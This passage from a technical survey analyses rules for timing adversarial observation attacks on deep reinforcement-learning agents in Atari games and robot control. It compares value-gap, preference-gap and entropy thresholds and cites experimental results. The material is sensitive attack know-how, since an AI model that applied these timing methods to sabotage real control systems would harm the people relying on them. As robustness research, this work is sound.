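Adding a constant k to every Q-value in a state raises V(s) by k, because V(s) is an average of the Q-values. The value gap is the highest Q-value minus the lowest, so k cancels and the gap does not change. The preference gap of a softmaxed DQN does not change either, because adding k multiplies every exponential by the same factor. A state with any given V(s) can therefore have any value gap.

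Such constants arise in practice. Because HalfCheetah episodes do not end when the robot tips over, adding a bonus of 1 to the reward at every step would not change the best policy or the value gaps. With γ = 0.99, however, it would raise every Q-value by about 100 in the long run, so the attacker would have to retune any threshold on V(s).

Four positions in Pong show the problem within a single game. The values are again invented, and they cover only the current point, without discounting. The victim is greedy, so V(s) equals the highest Q-value.

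| Position | Q-values (up, stay, down) | V(s) | Value gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball near the paddle | 1.0, 0.2, −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ball already past the opponent | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Difficult save, then an even rally | 0, −1, −1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ball already missed | −1, −1, −1 | −1.0 | 0 |

The first two positions have the same state value, so no threshold on V(s) can separate them. With a high-value threshold of 0.5, the attacker perturbs both, but perturbing the second achieves nothing because the victim has won the point whatever it does. The attacker also ignores the difficult save, where a wrong move would lose the point.

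The low-value rule makes the opposite mistake. With a threshold of −0.5, the attacker acts only when the victim has already missed the ball, so the attack is wasted. With a threshold of 0.5, it also attacks during the difficult save, but it still attacks after the miss and skips the position with the largest value gap. A value-gap threshold of 0.6 would pick exactly the two positions where the move matters.

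A state-value trigger can still beat blind timing if high or low values happen to coincide with important decisions. Whether they do depends on the game and the victim, so the attacker has to test it experimentally.

### An eavesdropper's estimate of the stakes

State values become much more useful when the attacker compares them across possible next states. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed such a rule for an attacker who can alter the victim's observations but has no access to the victim's network or environment. The attacker can only eavesdrop on the victim's actions and rewards. They give the example of a vehicle that sends camera images to a remote server and receives commands over a separate channel.

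From these recordings the attacker trains two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The other, which they call the assessor, estimates the value of a state from the rewards that followed it in the recordings. At each step the attacker then:

1. predicts the next state for every available action;
2. estimates the value of each predicted state;
3. computes the preference gap of Lin and colleagues from these values instead of Q-values;
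4. attacks if the gap reaches β.

The substitution works because Q(s,a) is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. If the value of every next state rises by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, so the rule avoids the weakness of the simple triggers. When the ball is already past the opponent, all the predicted states should have about the same value, so the attacker would wait.

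The calculation leaves out the immediate reward, so it would miss a decision that affected only that reward. This matters little in Pong, where the point comes some time after the stroke. The rule also needs more computation than a threshold on V(s), because it makes one prediction and one valuation for each action, or six of each per step in Pong.

A simpler method would be to train a copy of the victim's policy on the recorded actions and use the copy's preference gap. Inkawhich and colleagues rejected this because the copy is trained on only one policy's behaviour and never learns which actions cause the delayed rewards, whereas the victim learned this by trial and error. If a DQN almost always moves up in a certain position, the copy will predict "up" with confidence, whether or not the move matters. The argument is weaker for a victim that samples its actions, as PPO agents do, since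 a good enough copy would reproduce the victim's probabilities and therefore its preference gap. Inkawhich and colleagues also considered the assessor insufficient alone, because it gives one value per state and no information about what other actions would lead to.

This objection partly applies to the combined method too, because both of its networks also learn from the victim's normal behaviour, which includes few bad actions.

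Inkawhich and colleagues tested the rule on DQN and PPO victims in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, over 30,000 time steps. They trained the victims with random noise in the images so that any damage would come from the attack rather than from noise alone. The attacker computed perturbations with the fast gradient method on a copy of the policy. The rule did much better than attacking at random steps with the same kind of perturbation, which is good evidence that the timing helped.

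Inkawhich and colleagues' rule did worse than Lin and colleagues' rule applied to a substitute agent trained in the real environment. The substitute provided stronger perturbations as well as better timing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. Inkawhich and colleagues attributed the limits of their rule mainly to the assessor's noisy estimates. This is plausible because the assessor had to predict exact values from sparse and variable rewards.

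### Continuous actions

The eavesdropper's rule, the preference gap and the value gap all require a list of actions to try. A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the torques at its joints, so no such list exists. Even allowing three settings for each of the Humanoid's 17 action components would give about 129 million combinations.

The victim's action probabilities cannot replace the state value measure. A TD3 policy outputs a single action without probabilities. PPO policies for robots commonly output the mean of a Gaussian whose spread is the same in every state, as Xiong and colleagues also assume in their theoretical analysis. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its spread, so such a policy has the same entropy when the robot is running steadily as when it is about to fall. An entropy threshold would therefore trigger an attack at every step or at none.

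With continuous actions, the value gap is still well defined, but the attacker would have to search for the best and worst actions at every step. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that even searching for the best action generally takes too much computation. Algorithms such as TD3 avoid this search by training the policy to output an action with a high Q-value, which gives the attacker an approximate maximum but no minimum. Computing V(s) takes only one pass through PPO's critic, or one pass each through TD3's policy and Q-function. State-value triggers are therefore easier to compute, but that doesn't make V(s) a better measure of how much the choice of action matters.

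With a Q-function, an attacker could do better by estimating the damage of the perturbation itself. If ô is the perturbed observation, the estimated loss is:

Q(o, π(o)) − Q(o, π(ô))

One of the perturbation methods that Xiong and colleagues tested already searches for the ô that minimises the second term. The attacker could apply the perturbation only when the difference exceeds a threshold. This rule accounts for which actions the perturbation can produce, but the attacker has to compute a perturbation at every step, including those it does not attack.

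PPO's critic cannot provide this estimate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) explains that V(ô) is the value of really being in the state that ô depicts. The robot, however, is still in its original state and has only chosen the action that would suit the depicted state. An attacker would need to train a separate Q-function, which can be done with unattacked episodes.

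In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead train a strategy for when to attack. Their Tentative Frame Attack, designed for continuous control, keeps the perturbation method fixed and trains this strategy while the victim acts. They report that it did more damage than attacking at every step, which can happen when some perturbations would have helped the victim.

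### Critics in recent attacks

Several attacks from 2026 use value estimates to decide how to perturb an observation, but not when. *CIVA* (2026) restricts its perturbations to directions that affect the critic's estimate, but starts attacking at a fixed point, step 200. In Pong it reduced the reward by 86%, compared with 67% for the strongest alternative. Zhang and colleagues include an attack on the critic's output in their benchmark, but time it with fixed schedules. They found early perturbations especially harmful, which is a problem for a rule that waits until the victim is already in a bad state.

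He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, also use learned Q- and V-functions to shape perturbations. In their continuous-control experiments, two timed attacks did worse than the other methods, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of identifying critical frames and setting thresholds. Timed attacks also perturb fewer steps by design, which could explain some of the difference.

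Work that selects states has moved towards measuring their importance more directly. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises uniform attacks on robots for ignoring differences in vulnerability between states, and proposes a selective attack. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) call a state critical if replacing the victim's action with a random one sharply lowers the victim's performance. They train a second policy to find a limited number of these states, then use them to train an opponent that disrupts the victim through its own moves, without altering any observations. Under this definition, a state in which the point is already won or lost would not count as critical, however high or low its value.

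## Why the rules fail when a policy is nearly indifferent

An attacker who uses the preference gap waits whenever the gap is small. Waiting is correct if the victim's actions are equally good, as in Pong when the ball is on the far side of the screen. But the gap can also be small when a wrong action would greatly reduce the victim's reward. A near-indifferent policy, whose action probabilities or softmaxed Q-values are almost equal in most states, may go unattacked for a whole episode even though an attacker could easily harm it.

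### A temperature that hides the stakes

Suppose a DQN's Q-values in a typical state are 10.0, 9.8 and 9.7. At T = 1, the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, so c is 0.10. At T = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and c is 0.80. If every state has these Q-values, an attacker with β = 0.5 never attacks at the higher temperature and always attacks at the lower one, although the victim and its behaviour are the same. The attacker's decision changes at T ≈ 0.19.

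Lin and colleagues set T to 1 in their experiments. With two actions, reaching β = 0.5 then requires a value gap of 1.10. In a game where the gap is usually 0.3, the victim will seem indifferent in almost every state. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, far fewer frames met a given entropy threshold when the victim was a DQN, and they inferred that the use of Q-values was the reason.

### Entropy bonuses and too little training

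An A3C agent outputs probabilities directly, so the attacker has no temperature to choose. But if the agent trained with an entropy bonus, the weight α on that bonus has the same effect as a temperature. In Pong, for example, a move that decides a point might involve two actions with a value gap of 2.0. With α = 5, the victim chooses the right action with probability 0.60 and the wrong one with 0.40, so c is only 0.20. A weight this large would be unusual, but the probabilities depend on the size of α relative to the value gap, so α = 0.01 gives the same probabilities when the gap is 0.004.

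Forcing the wrong move would still lower this victim's expected return by 0.60 × 2.0 = 1.20. With two actions, the better one always has a probability of at least one half, so the loss is never less than half the value gap. So an attacker would be badly wrong to conclude from c = 0.20 that little is at stake.

Too little training can have a similar effect. A new policy network often gives all actions almost equal probabilities, and training changes them mainly in the states that the agent visits. Suppose a policy has separate parameters for each state, starts with two equally likely actions, and takes one exact policy-gradient step of size 0.01 per visit. Then c is 0.10 after 20 visits to a state with a value gap of 2.0, and 0.67 after 4,000 visits to a state with a value gap of 0.1. An attacker with β = 0.3 would skip the first state, which decides a point, and attack in the second, where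 the choice of action matters little.

Real networks share parameters between states, which probably makes the contrast less extreme. But the problem could still affect anyone who tests an agent partway through training or cares about how a finished agent behaves in rare situations.

### Duplicate actions

Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three effects. A victim that always moves up in a given state may give each of the two "up" actions a probability of 0.5 and the other four a probability of 0. Then c is 0.5, so an attacker with β = 0.6 doesn't attack in that state, however much the move matters. The normalised entropy is log 2 / log 6, or 0.39, so an entropy threshold of 0.3 would also miss this state.

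An entropy bonus makes the victim likely to split its probability evenly between the two "up" actions. Without the bonus, the split depends on how training went. The victim may put nearly all its probability on one "up" action in one state and divide it evenly in the next, so c can vary between 0.5 and 1 even when the victim is equally certain of what to do.

### Small losses that add up

An attacker can measure the value gap correctly in every state and still miss most of the possible damage. If an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a value gap of 0.01, an attacker that requires a gap of 0.05 never acts. By the performance difference lemma, forcing the worst action at every step could reduce a greedy victim's return by up to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, provided the gap is still 0.01 in the states the victim reaches under attack. If rewards are discounted with γ = 0.99, the maximum loss is about 1.0,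 still 20 times the threshold.

*Increasing the Action Gap* includes a small example of the same effect. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating gives an immediate reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Eating once and then abstaining lowers the expected return by ε, so the value gap is ε. Eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), or 1.98ε when γ is 0.99.

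The loss only doubles because the agent soon reaches the bad state, where its choices no longer matter. If each bad choice lost the agent ε but left it in the same state, choosing badly every time would lose it ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε. An attacker who looks only at the value gap sees ε in both cases.

### Why fast control shrinks value gaps

Value gaps also depend on how often the victim acts. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second usually changes very little, even if the same mistake would be disastrous when kept up for a whole second. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that in a smoothly changing environment:

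Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(δt)

Here δt is the time between decisions, and O(δt) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. During one interval, the action yields a reward and moves the state by a distance, both proportional to δt. If V changes smoothly with the state, the action can therefore change the expected return only by an amount proportional to δt. As δt approaches zero, the Q-values of all actions approach V(s), and the value gap disappears.

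Suppose a sustained wrong action lowers the victim's return by 0.5 per second. The value gap at each step is 0.05 if the victim acts 10 times per second, and 0.01 if it acts 50 times per second. An attacker with a threshold of 0.05 attacks the slower victim at every step but never attacks the faster one, although a continuous attack would do the same damage per second to both. For the faster victim, 1,000 steps with a gap of 0.01 amount to 20 seconds of play.

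The proof assumes smoothness, which can fail at the moments an attacker cares about most. In Pong, the paddle either reaches the ball or misses it, so a tiny difference in paddle position can decide a point and create a large value gap even when decisions are frequent.

Tallec and colleagues credit Baird with identifying the problem in 1994. Baird's solution, advantage updating, learns the advantage divided by the length of the interval:

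A_δt(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / δt

This quantity does not vanish as δt shrinks. In the example above, the best and worst actions differ by 0.5 per second for both victims, so an attacker could use the same threshold on both. For any one victim, however, dividing by a constant only rescales the threshold. The attacker still judges each step separately and would select the same steps.

The evidence that short intervals cause trouble comes from experiments on learning, not on attacks. Tallec and colleagues found that standard deep Q-learning collapsed with small time steps. *Increasing the Action Gap* tested a simulated bicycle that needed a decision every hundredth of a second and typically took at least 50,000 steps to reach its goal. Agents in its Atari experiments acted about 15 times per second. In one episode of Space Invaders, an ordinary DQN had markedly smaller gaps between its best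 and second-best actions than agents trained with the paper's gap-widening rules.

An attacker could respond to small gaps by lowering the threshold, but the victim's estimation errors do not necessarily shrink with the gaps. Tallec and colleagues point out that when the errors are much larger than the time step δt, the network is likely to rank the actions wrongly. The attacker would then often choose when to attack and which action to force based on noise.

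Some agents learn the distribution of returns for each action rather than just the average. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) proved in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the distributions for different actions also converge as decisions become more frequent, but that in some random environments the distance between them shrinks only with the square root of δt. Acting 100 times as often then divides the value gap by 100 but this distance by only 10. A threshold on the distance would therefore keep triggering attacks at higher decision frequencies than a threshold on the value gap. However, two actions can have the same average return and differ only in how much their returns vary, and swapping one for the other would not lower the victim's expected return.

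Researchers are still working on this problem. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses a rate of advantage to restore the information about actions that Q loses, and *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) concerns learning a similar quantity from ordinary recorded steps. Tallec and colleagues left A3C and PPO out of their study because these algorithms may not be affected with the right settings, so the implications for attack timing are clearest for DQN victims.

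### High stakes against easy flips

All these examples assume that the attacker can force any action. In practice, perturbations have a limited size, and some actions are much easier to change than others. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, proved a result that shows why. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value, and let g_a be its lead over another action a:

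g_a = Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a)

Let L_a be the most this lead can change per unit of perturbation. A perturbation smaller than g_a/L_a cannot make action a overtake a*. If the perturbation is smaller than this ratio for every other action, the victim's choice cannot change.

In the Pong position with the ball near the paddle, "up", "stay" and "down" have Q-values of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.0. If every L_a is 10, forcing "stay" requires a perturbation of at least 0.08, and forcing "down" at least 0.20. An attacker limited to 0.1 may be able to force "stay", which would lower the Q-value by 0.8, but cannot force "down", which would lower it by 2.0. With this limit, an attacker who always aims for the least preferred action would waste the attack.

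The lead g_a is the difference that the perturbation has to overcome. If the Q-values are accurate, it is also the return that a greedy victim loses by taking a. A perturbation of size ε at any one step can therefore reduce such a victim's return by at most ε times the largest L_a. In this example the limit is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and it would be the same if the value gap were 20. To do more damage in one step, the attacker needs a state where the network is more sensitive, and it can't identify those states from the value gap.

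The theorem guarantees that small perturbations fail, but not that larger ones succeed, so a near-tie is not always easy to flip. Kos and Song mapped the actions that an A3C agent chose for slightly altered versions of one Pong frame, sampling the policy seven times for each version. The map was fragmented even after they merged duplicate actions, with different actions chosen for very similar images, so sensitivity can evidently vary a lot even around a single frame.

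Threshold rules estimate how much harm a changed action would do, but not how likely a perturbation is to change it. To see when this matters, suppose the largest lead that a perturbation can overcome varies randomly between states, following an exponential distribution with mean d. The perturbation then overcomes a lead of g with probability e^(−g/d). If it succeeds, the harm is g, so the expected harm is g × e^(−g/d).

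| Cost of the change, g | Expected harm, weak attacker (d = 0.5) | Expected harm, strong attacker (d = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.34 |

For the strong attacker, states with larger gaps are better targets, which is the premise of the threshold rules. The weak attacker does best at a gap of 0.5, and a state with a gap of 0.1 is a better target than one with a gap of 2.0. The exponential distribution is only a convenient assumption, but the pattern is similar whenever the chance of success falls quickly enough as the gap grows. The rule of Lin and colleagues therefore makes more sense with their Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which are optimized to force the attacker's chosen action, than with a single fast gradient sign step of a fixed small size.

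States where the policy is nearly indifferent for reasons unrelated to value may be the best targets. In the rarely visited state with c = 0.10, the value gap is 2.0, but the network's outputs for the two actions are almost equal. If the victim always takes its most likely action, a small perturbation may be enough to make it choose the worse action and lose 2.0 in value. An attacker using the preference gap would skip this state.

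Li and colleagues train an attacker with a reward that accounts for both how easily the victim's action can be changed and how much the change harms the victim. The reward increases with the share of perturbations that change the victim's action and with the drop in the victim's return, and it decreases when the attacker attacks often.

### Measurements of resistance

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, measured how hard it was to change a victim's action at each step of an episode. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, averaged the resulting Q-values, and had the victim choose the action with the highest average. They then calculated a certified radius, below which no perturbation can change that choice:

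r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the highest and second-highest averages, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The radius is zero when the two best actions tie and grows as the gap between q₁ and q₂ widens.

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods, including ordinary DQN training and several designed for robustness. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically with every method. Wu and colleagues give the ball flying towards the paddle as an example of a "confident state", which suggests that the radius is larger then. If so, the steps that matter most in Pong are also among the hardest to attack, for both robustly and ordinarily trained victims. This is the best available evidence that the stakes of a step conflict with the ease of attacking it, but it is indirect, because a certified radius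 is a lower bound and not the probability that an attack will succeed.

In Pong, the victims most resistant to attack were trained with the method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It trains the network to keep the best action ahead of the others by a small constant margin under any allowed perturbation, whether or not the choice matters much. In the road-crossing game Freeway, the most resistant victims were trained with the method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which allows a perturbation to switch the choice between actions with very similar Q-values and otherwise requires a margin of half the difference between them. This kind of training should protect the victim best where a wrong action does the most harm, which is where a value-gap attacker would concentrate its attacks.

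A victim's average margin does not reliably predict how often an attack will change its actions. Yang and colleagues used their theorem to estimate the safe perturbation size for agents balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over many states. When 10% of observations were adversarially perturbed, the average for an ordinary DQN was 0.169, and the agent took the same action as it would have on clean observations 62% of the time. When 20% were perturbed, the average was almost the same, at 0.171, but agreement fell to 10%. The share of perturbed observations doubled, but the share of changed actions more than doubled, so the higher frequency of perturbations probably does not explain all of the drop. Agents trained with Yang and colleagues' method, which learns to recognise perturbed observations, had averages of 0.248 and 0.236 and agreement above 98% in both cases.

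Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar relationship for action probabilities. To a first approximation, the preferred action's lead under attack is its normal lead minus an amount that depends on the perturbation's size and the network's sensitivity. They trained agents to have larger leads and lower sensitivity, and these agents were more robust than agents trained with other methods on five Atari games. This result fits the theory, but because the training changed both properties, it does not show how much the larger leads contributed. The training also pushes up the preference gap in every state, which makes the gap less useful for telling important states from trivial ones.

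### Four possible repairs

An attacker can address some of these failures by changing the measure or the threshold. The four changes below rest on mathematical arguments, and their effect on a real attack would have to be tested.

Using the raw gap between the highest and lowest Q-values fixes the temperature problem, since the gap for Q-values of 10.0, 9.8 and 9.7 is 0.3 at any temperature. For a DQN, it also fixes the problem of duplicate actions, because copying an action changes neither the highest nor the lowest value. It does not help with an A3C victim unless the attacker can get Q-values from somewhere else.

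The right threshold still depends on how the victim learned. One learning rule in *Increasing the Action Gap* widens the gap in the cake example from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2) without changing the best policy. This larger gap happens to equal the value lost by eating cake at every opportunity, so the rule accounts for repeated mistakes, but only while the agent remains in the same state. That almost never happens in a game where the ball keeps moving.

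Lowering the temperature can repair the scale problem for a DQN, but the attacker has to know how far to lower it. With two actions, it is equivalent to lowering the threshold; for example, β = 0.5 at T = 0.1 selects the same states as β = 0.055 at T = 1. With duplicate actions, c still cannot exceed 0.5 when two actions tie for best. If the temperature is too low, c approaches 1 wherever one action is even slightly better than the rest, and the attacker attacks almost all the time.

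**Merging equivalent actions.** For an A3C victim in Pong, the attacker adds up the probabilities of actions with the same effect, so the victim that splits its probability between two "up" actions has c = 1. For a DQN, it is better to merge the Q-values before applying the softmax. If a game has three copies of "up" and one of "down", all equally good, adding up the softmax probabilities gives 0.75 and 0.25, so c is 0.5 even though the choice doesn't matter. Keeping one Q-value for each effect gives c = 0.

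Merging duplicate actions fixes only the problem those duplicates cause, and a fixed list may miss some duplicates. For example, when a paddle is at the top of the screen, "up" may have the same effect as "stay".

The attacker can rank states by their preference gap, recorded over several normal episodes, and set β so that, say, the top 25% qualify. This corrects a threshold that is too high or too low for the victim and gives the attacker more direct control over the attack rate, although the rate may drift once the attacks lead the victim into different states. In one set of experiments, Qu and colleagues used the average entropy of all frames as the threshold to make the comparison between games and training methods fair. This threshold is also relative, but it does not fix the share of frames that qualify.

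Ranking does not correct a wrong order, so the trivial state with c = 0.67 still ranks above the decisive state with c = 0.10. The attacker also has to act in the top quarter of states, even in an episode where no action matters and waiting would have been correct.

None of the four rules accounts for how easily the attacker can change the action, unlike a rule that estimates the damage the perturbation itself would do.

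None of the four solves the problem of small losses adding up either. Ranking would make the attacker act on 250 of the 1,000 steps with a value gap of 0.01, which would reduce the victim's return by at most 2.5 out of a possible 10. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would cause the full loss, but only because the attacker would then act on every step. If every step contributes equally and the losses add up, no timing rule can match the every-step attack with fewer perturbations.

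Timing can still help when small losses interact, as when a few wrong moves in a row put the ball out of reach, but the attacker then has to look several steps ahead. In one of their robustness tests, Wu and colleagues do this by following every sequence of actions that perturbations of a given size might cause and finding the lowest return. The search requires a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences can grow very quickly. In Pong, it produced useful guarantees only for a small range of perturbation sizes.

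## Experiments that vary the threshold

Researchers measure how a threshold affects an attack by running the same attack with many values of β. Each value gives an average attack rate and an average return. These pairs trace a curve from the victim's normal return, at an attack rate of 0%, to its return under the every-step attack, at 100%.

The shape of the curve shows how the damage builds up. If it is a straight line, the states with the largest preference gaps are no better targets than the rest. If it falls steeply and then levels off, attacking a small share of the steps does most of the damage. If it stays flat and drops only near 100%, the victim probably recovers from isolated mistakes.

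### Why β does not cap the number of attacks

Lin and colleagues left the cap Γ out of their rule, and the threshold β does not replace it. β applies to one state at a time, so the number of attacks depends on how many states meet the threshold. If five frames qualify each time the ball approaches the paddle, the attacker attacks 105 times in a game with 21 approaches and 200 times in a game with 40.

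Attacks also change which states the agent visits next. After a Pong victim misses the ball, the attack rate may fall because no move matters until play resumes, so the preference gaps are small for a few frames. Steering a driving agent towards a barrier may raise the attack rate because the agent then faces one critical decision after another. Counting the states that meet the threshold in normal play therefore gives only a rough estimate of how many attacks will occur.

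A successful attack can also end the episode early. Qu and colleagues found that episodes became shorter in all six of their games as they attacked more frames, because the victim lost a life or the game ended. The effect was especially clear in Breakout.

This distorts the attack rate. Suppose a normal episode has 1,000 steps, of which 100 qualify. An attacker whose perturbations all fail acts 100 times, for an attack rate of 10%. An attacker whose perturbations work may end the episode at step 200 after acting 40 times, for a rate of 20%. The second attacker uses fewer perturbations and does more damage, but has twice the attack rate.

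The reported attack rate also depends on how episodes are averaged. The mean of these two rates is 15%, but the two episodes together contain 140 attacks in 1,200 steps, or about 12%. Lin and colleagues report the average share of steps attacked in an episode.

Researchers should therefore report the number of attacks as well as the rate. In *Less is More* (2024), a trained attacker made driving agents crash in more than 70% of episodes in most cases, using three or four attacks. Those attacks took up about 10% of the steps in an episode, whereas six attacks in Breakout took up about 1%. The driving attacker was also trained with a cap on its attacks, but the number it used showed no significant positive correlation with the cap.

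Short episodes can also distort the measure of damage. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* measures damage by the safety violations in an episode. An attack that ends the episode early leaves less time for violations, so the total can fall even though the attack is more harmful. The paper therefore also reports violations per step and how often episodes end early. Similarly, if a victim receives a penalty at every step, ending its episode early can raise its return.

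### Setting β from normal episodes

Li and colleagues criticise threshold rules because the attacker has to choose the threshold by hand. The choice is less arbitrary when the attacker picks an attack rate and derives the threshold β from it by ranking the preference gaps from normal episodes.

For example, suppose an attacker records these 20 values, sorted from lowest to highest:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.48, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82, 0.91

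To attack 25% of steps, the attacker sets β to 0.48, roughly the 75% quantile, so that the top five values qualify.

| Target attack rate | States that should qualify | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.15 |

If a second victim had gaps one tenth as large in the same states, the attacker would need β = 0.048 to attack the same five steps. With β = 0.48, it would never attack.

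Calibrating the threshold properly requires several complete episodes, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a thousand frames from one episode may include only a few distinct situations.

The attacker then has to test β in attacked episodes. If the target is 25% and the measured rate is 35%, the attacker can raise β and test again. The rate may not match the target exactly, because every change in β also changes the course of the game.

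This method fails when too many values are tied. If a nearly deterministic victim has c = 1 in 60% of states, no value of β gives an attack rate of 25%. Setting β to 1 gives 60%, and any higher value gives zero. The attacker could instead attack a random 42% of the tied states, since 0.42 × 60% is about 25%.

### Five Atari games in 2017

Lin and colleagues tested their rule on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each game, they attacked one victim trained with A3C and one trained with DQN, using T = 1 in the DQN's softmax.

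They used Carlini-Wagner perturbations to push the victim toward its least preferred action. They stopped each search once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels of an 8-bit image.

They ran this attack with different values of β and plotted the victim's total reward against the attack rate. On each curve, they marked the lowest attack rate at which the reward fell to its level under the every-step attack. This rate averaged 25%.

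Because 25% is an average, some games may have needed a much higher rate. Choosing the lowest rate that reaches a target can also make the attack look more efficient than it is, because one unlucky run by the victim may bring the curve down to the target at a lower rate than the attack usually needs. Lin and colleagues do not say how many episodes they averaged for each point, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

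The DQN victims were more vulnerable than the A3C victims in most, and possibly all, of the games other than Pong. The curves use the attack rate instead of β, so the different scales of the two victims' outputs do not by themselves explain this. Lin and colleagues noted that A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Two training algorithms are limited evidence for this, and Qu and colleagues later found a counterexample. In Space Invaders, their victim trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored higher than their DQN victim when neither was attacked, but its score fell faster as they altered more pixels.

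### Good timing or a redundant every-step attack?

Lin and colleagues did not include a control that attacked the same share of steps at random, so the 25% result does not establish that the preference gap picked out the important steps. The every-step attack may have used many more perturbations than it needed, in which case another choice of steps might have worked just as well.

Suppose a Pong victim loses the point if an attacker perturbs any of the ten steps before the ball arrives, and wins it otherwise. An attacker who perturbs 25% of steps at random hits at least one of those ten with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. The victim's average return is then about −20, so random timing does almost as well as attacking every step, which gives the minimum return of −21.

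If a single step decides each point, the random attacker hits that step only 25% of the time, while a good timing rule could hit it every time. Varying β alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

The 25% result still shows that attacking at every step was unnecessary, but not that 25% was close to the minimum for this rule. In a later test in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), attacking at only six steps with the same rule was enough to defeat a Pong agent.

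### Six games and four training algorithms in 2019

Qu and colleagues varied the threshold of their entropy rule, where a higher threshold means more attacks. They ran the experiments on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider, and repeated each experiment 30 times. The victims came fully trained from a public collection and had been trained with DQN, PPO, A2C or ACKTR, another actor-critic method.

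The attacker could see the victim's action probabilities but not its weights. In the main sweep, it altered four pixels in each selected frame. It searched for untargeted perturbations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates.

The victims' rewards generally fell as the threshold rose, but the useful range differed widely between games. In Breakout, the PPO, A2C and ACKTR victims' rewards fell to zero when the threshold was above 0.3. In Qbert, all four victims scored below 2,000 when the threshold was above 0.6, whereas the PPO victim had scored 14,000 without attack.

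Differences between algorithms were just as large. In Pong and Seaquest, the PPO victims were the most sensitive to a rising threshold, while the DQN victims were barely affected until it was close to 1. Qu and colleagues attributed the DQN result to the softmaxed Q-values, which left far fewer frames below a given threshold.

The DQN victims therefore seemed robust partly because the attacker rarely attacked them. This apparent robustness can be misleading. In a separate Breakout experiment, the attacker changed only one pixel per frame, and attacking an average of six frames out of 535 cut the DQN victim's reward from 224 to 13.7. With the same timing settings, the attacker perturbed 27 frames against the PPO victim, whose reward also fell sharply.

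A threshold that works for one training algorithm may be useless for another. To compare the robustness of two victim policies, a tester should therefore use the same number or rate of attacks on both, rather than the same threshold.

Qu and colleagues did not compare their rule with random timing in these experiments either. However, redundancy is less likely to explain the result with six attacks than the result with an attack rate of 25%. A Breakout game has five lives, so six attacks are only slightly more than one per life. If one step in five is decisive and the agent loses a life whenever a decisive step is attacked, six random attacks would make it lose about one life on average. The entropy rule probably helped to choose the right moments here, although the exact size of its advantage is unknown.

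### Thresholds that adjust during the episode

More recent attacks often set the threshold from the victim's own recent values. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker choose a target frequency ξ. At each step t, the attacker compares the current value gap with all the earlier gaps. It acts only if both of these conditions hold:

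- the current gap is in the top share ξ of the gaps so far;
- the number of attacks so far is less than ξ × t.

With ξ = 0.25, an attack at step 100 requires a gap in the top quarter and fewer than 25 previous attacks. The second condition limits the number of attacks, which β does not. Unused attacks accumulate, so an attacker that attacks rarely early on can attack several times in a row later. The attack rate can still be below ξ because the gap must also be in the top quarter.

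Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, use a rolling threshold to decide when to corrupt the rewards of an agent that is still learning to control a wireless system. This is a different kind of attack, but the timing method would carry over. The agent has two critics, and the attacker measures the difference between their Q-values. A step qualifies if this difference is above the 75% quantile of the last 200 values. The attacker corrupts the reward on a qualifying step with probability p, so p = 0.5 means attacking about 12.5% of all steps.

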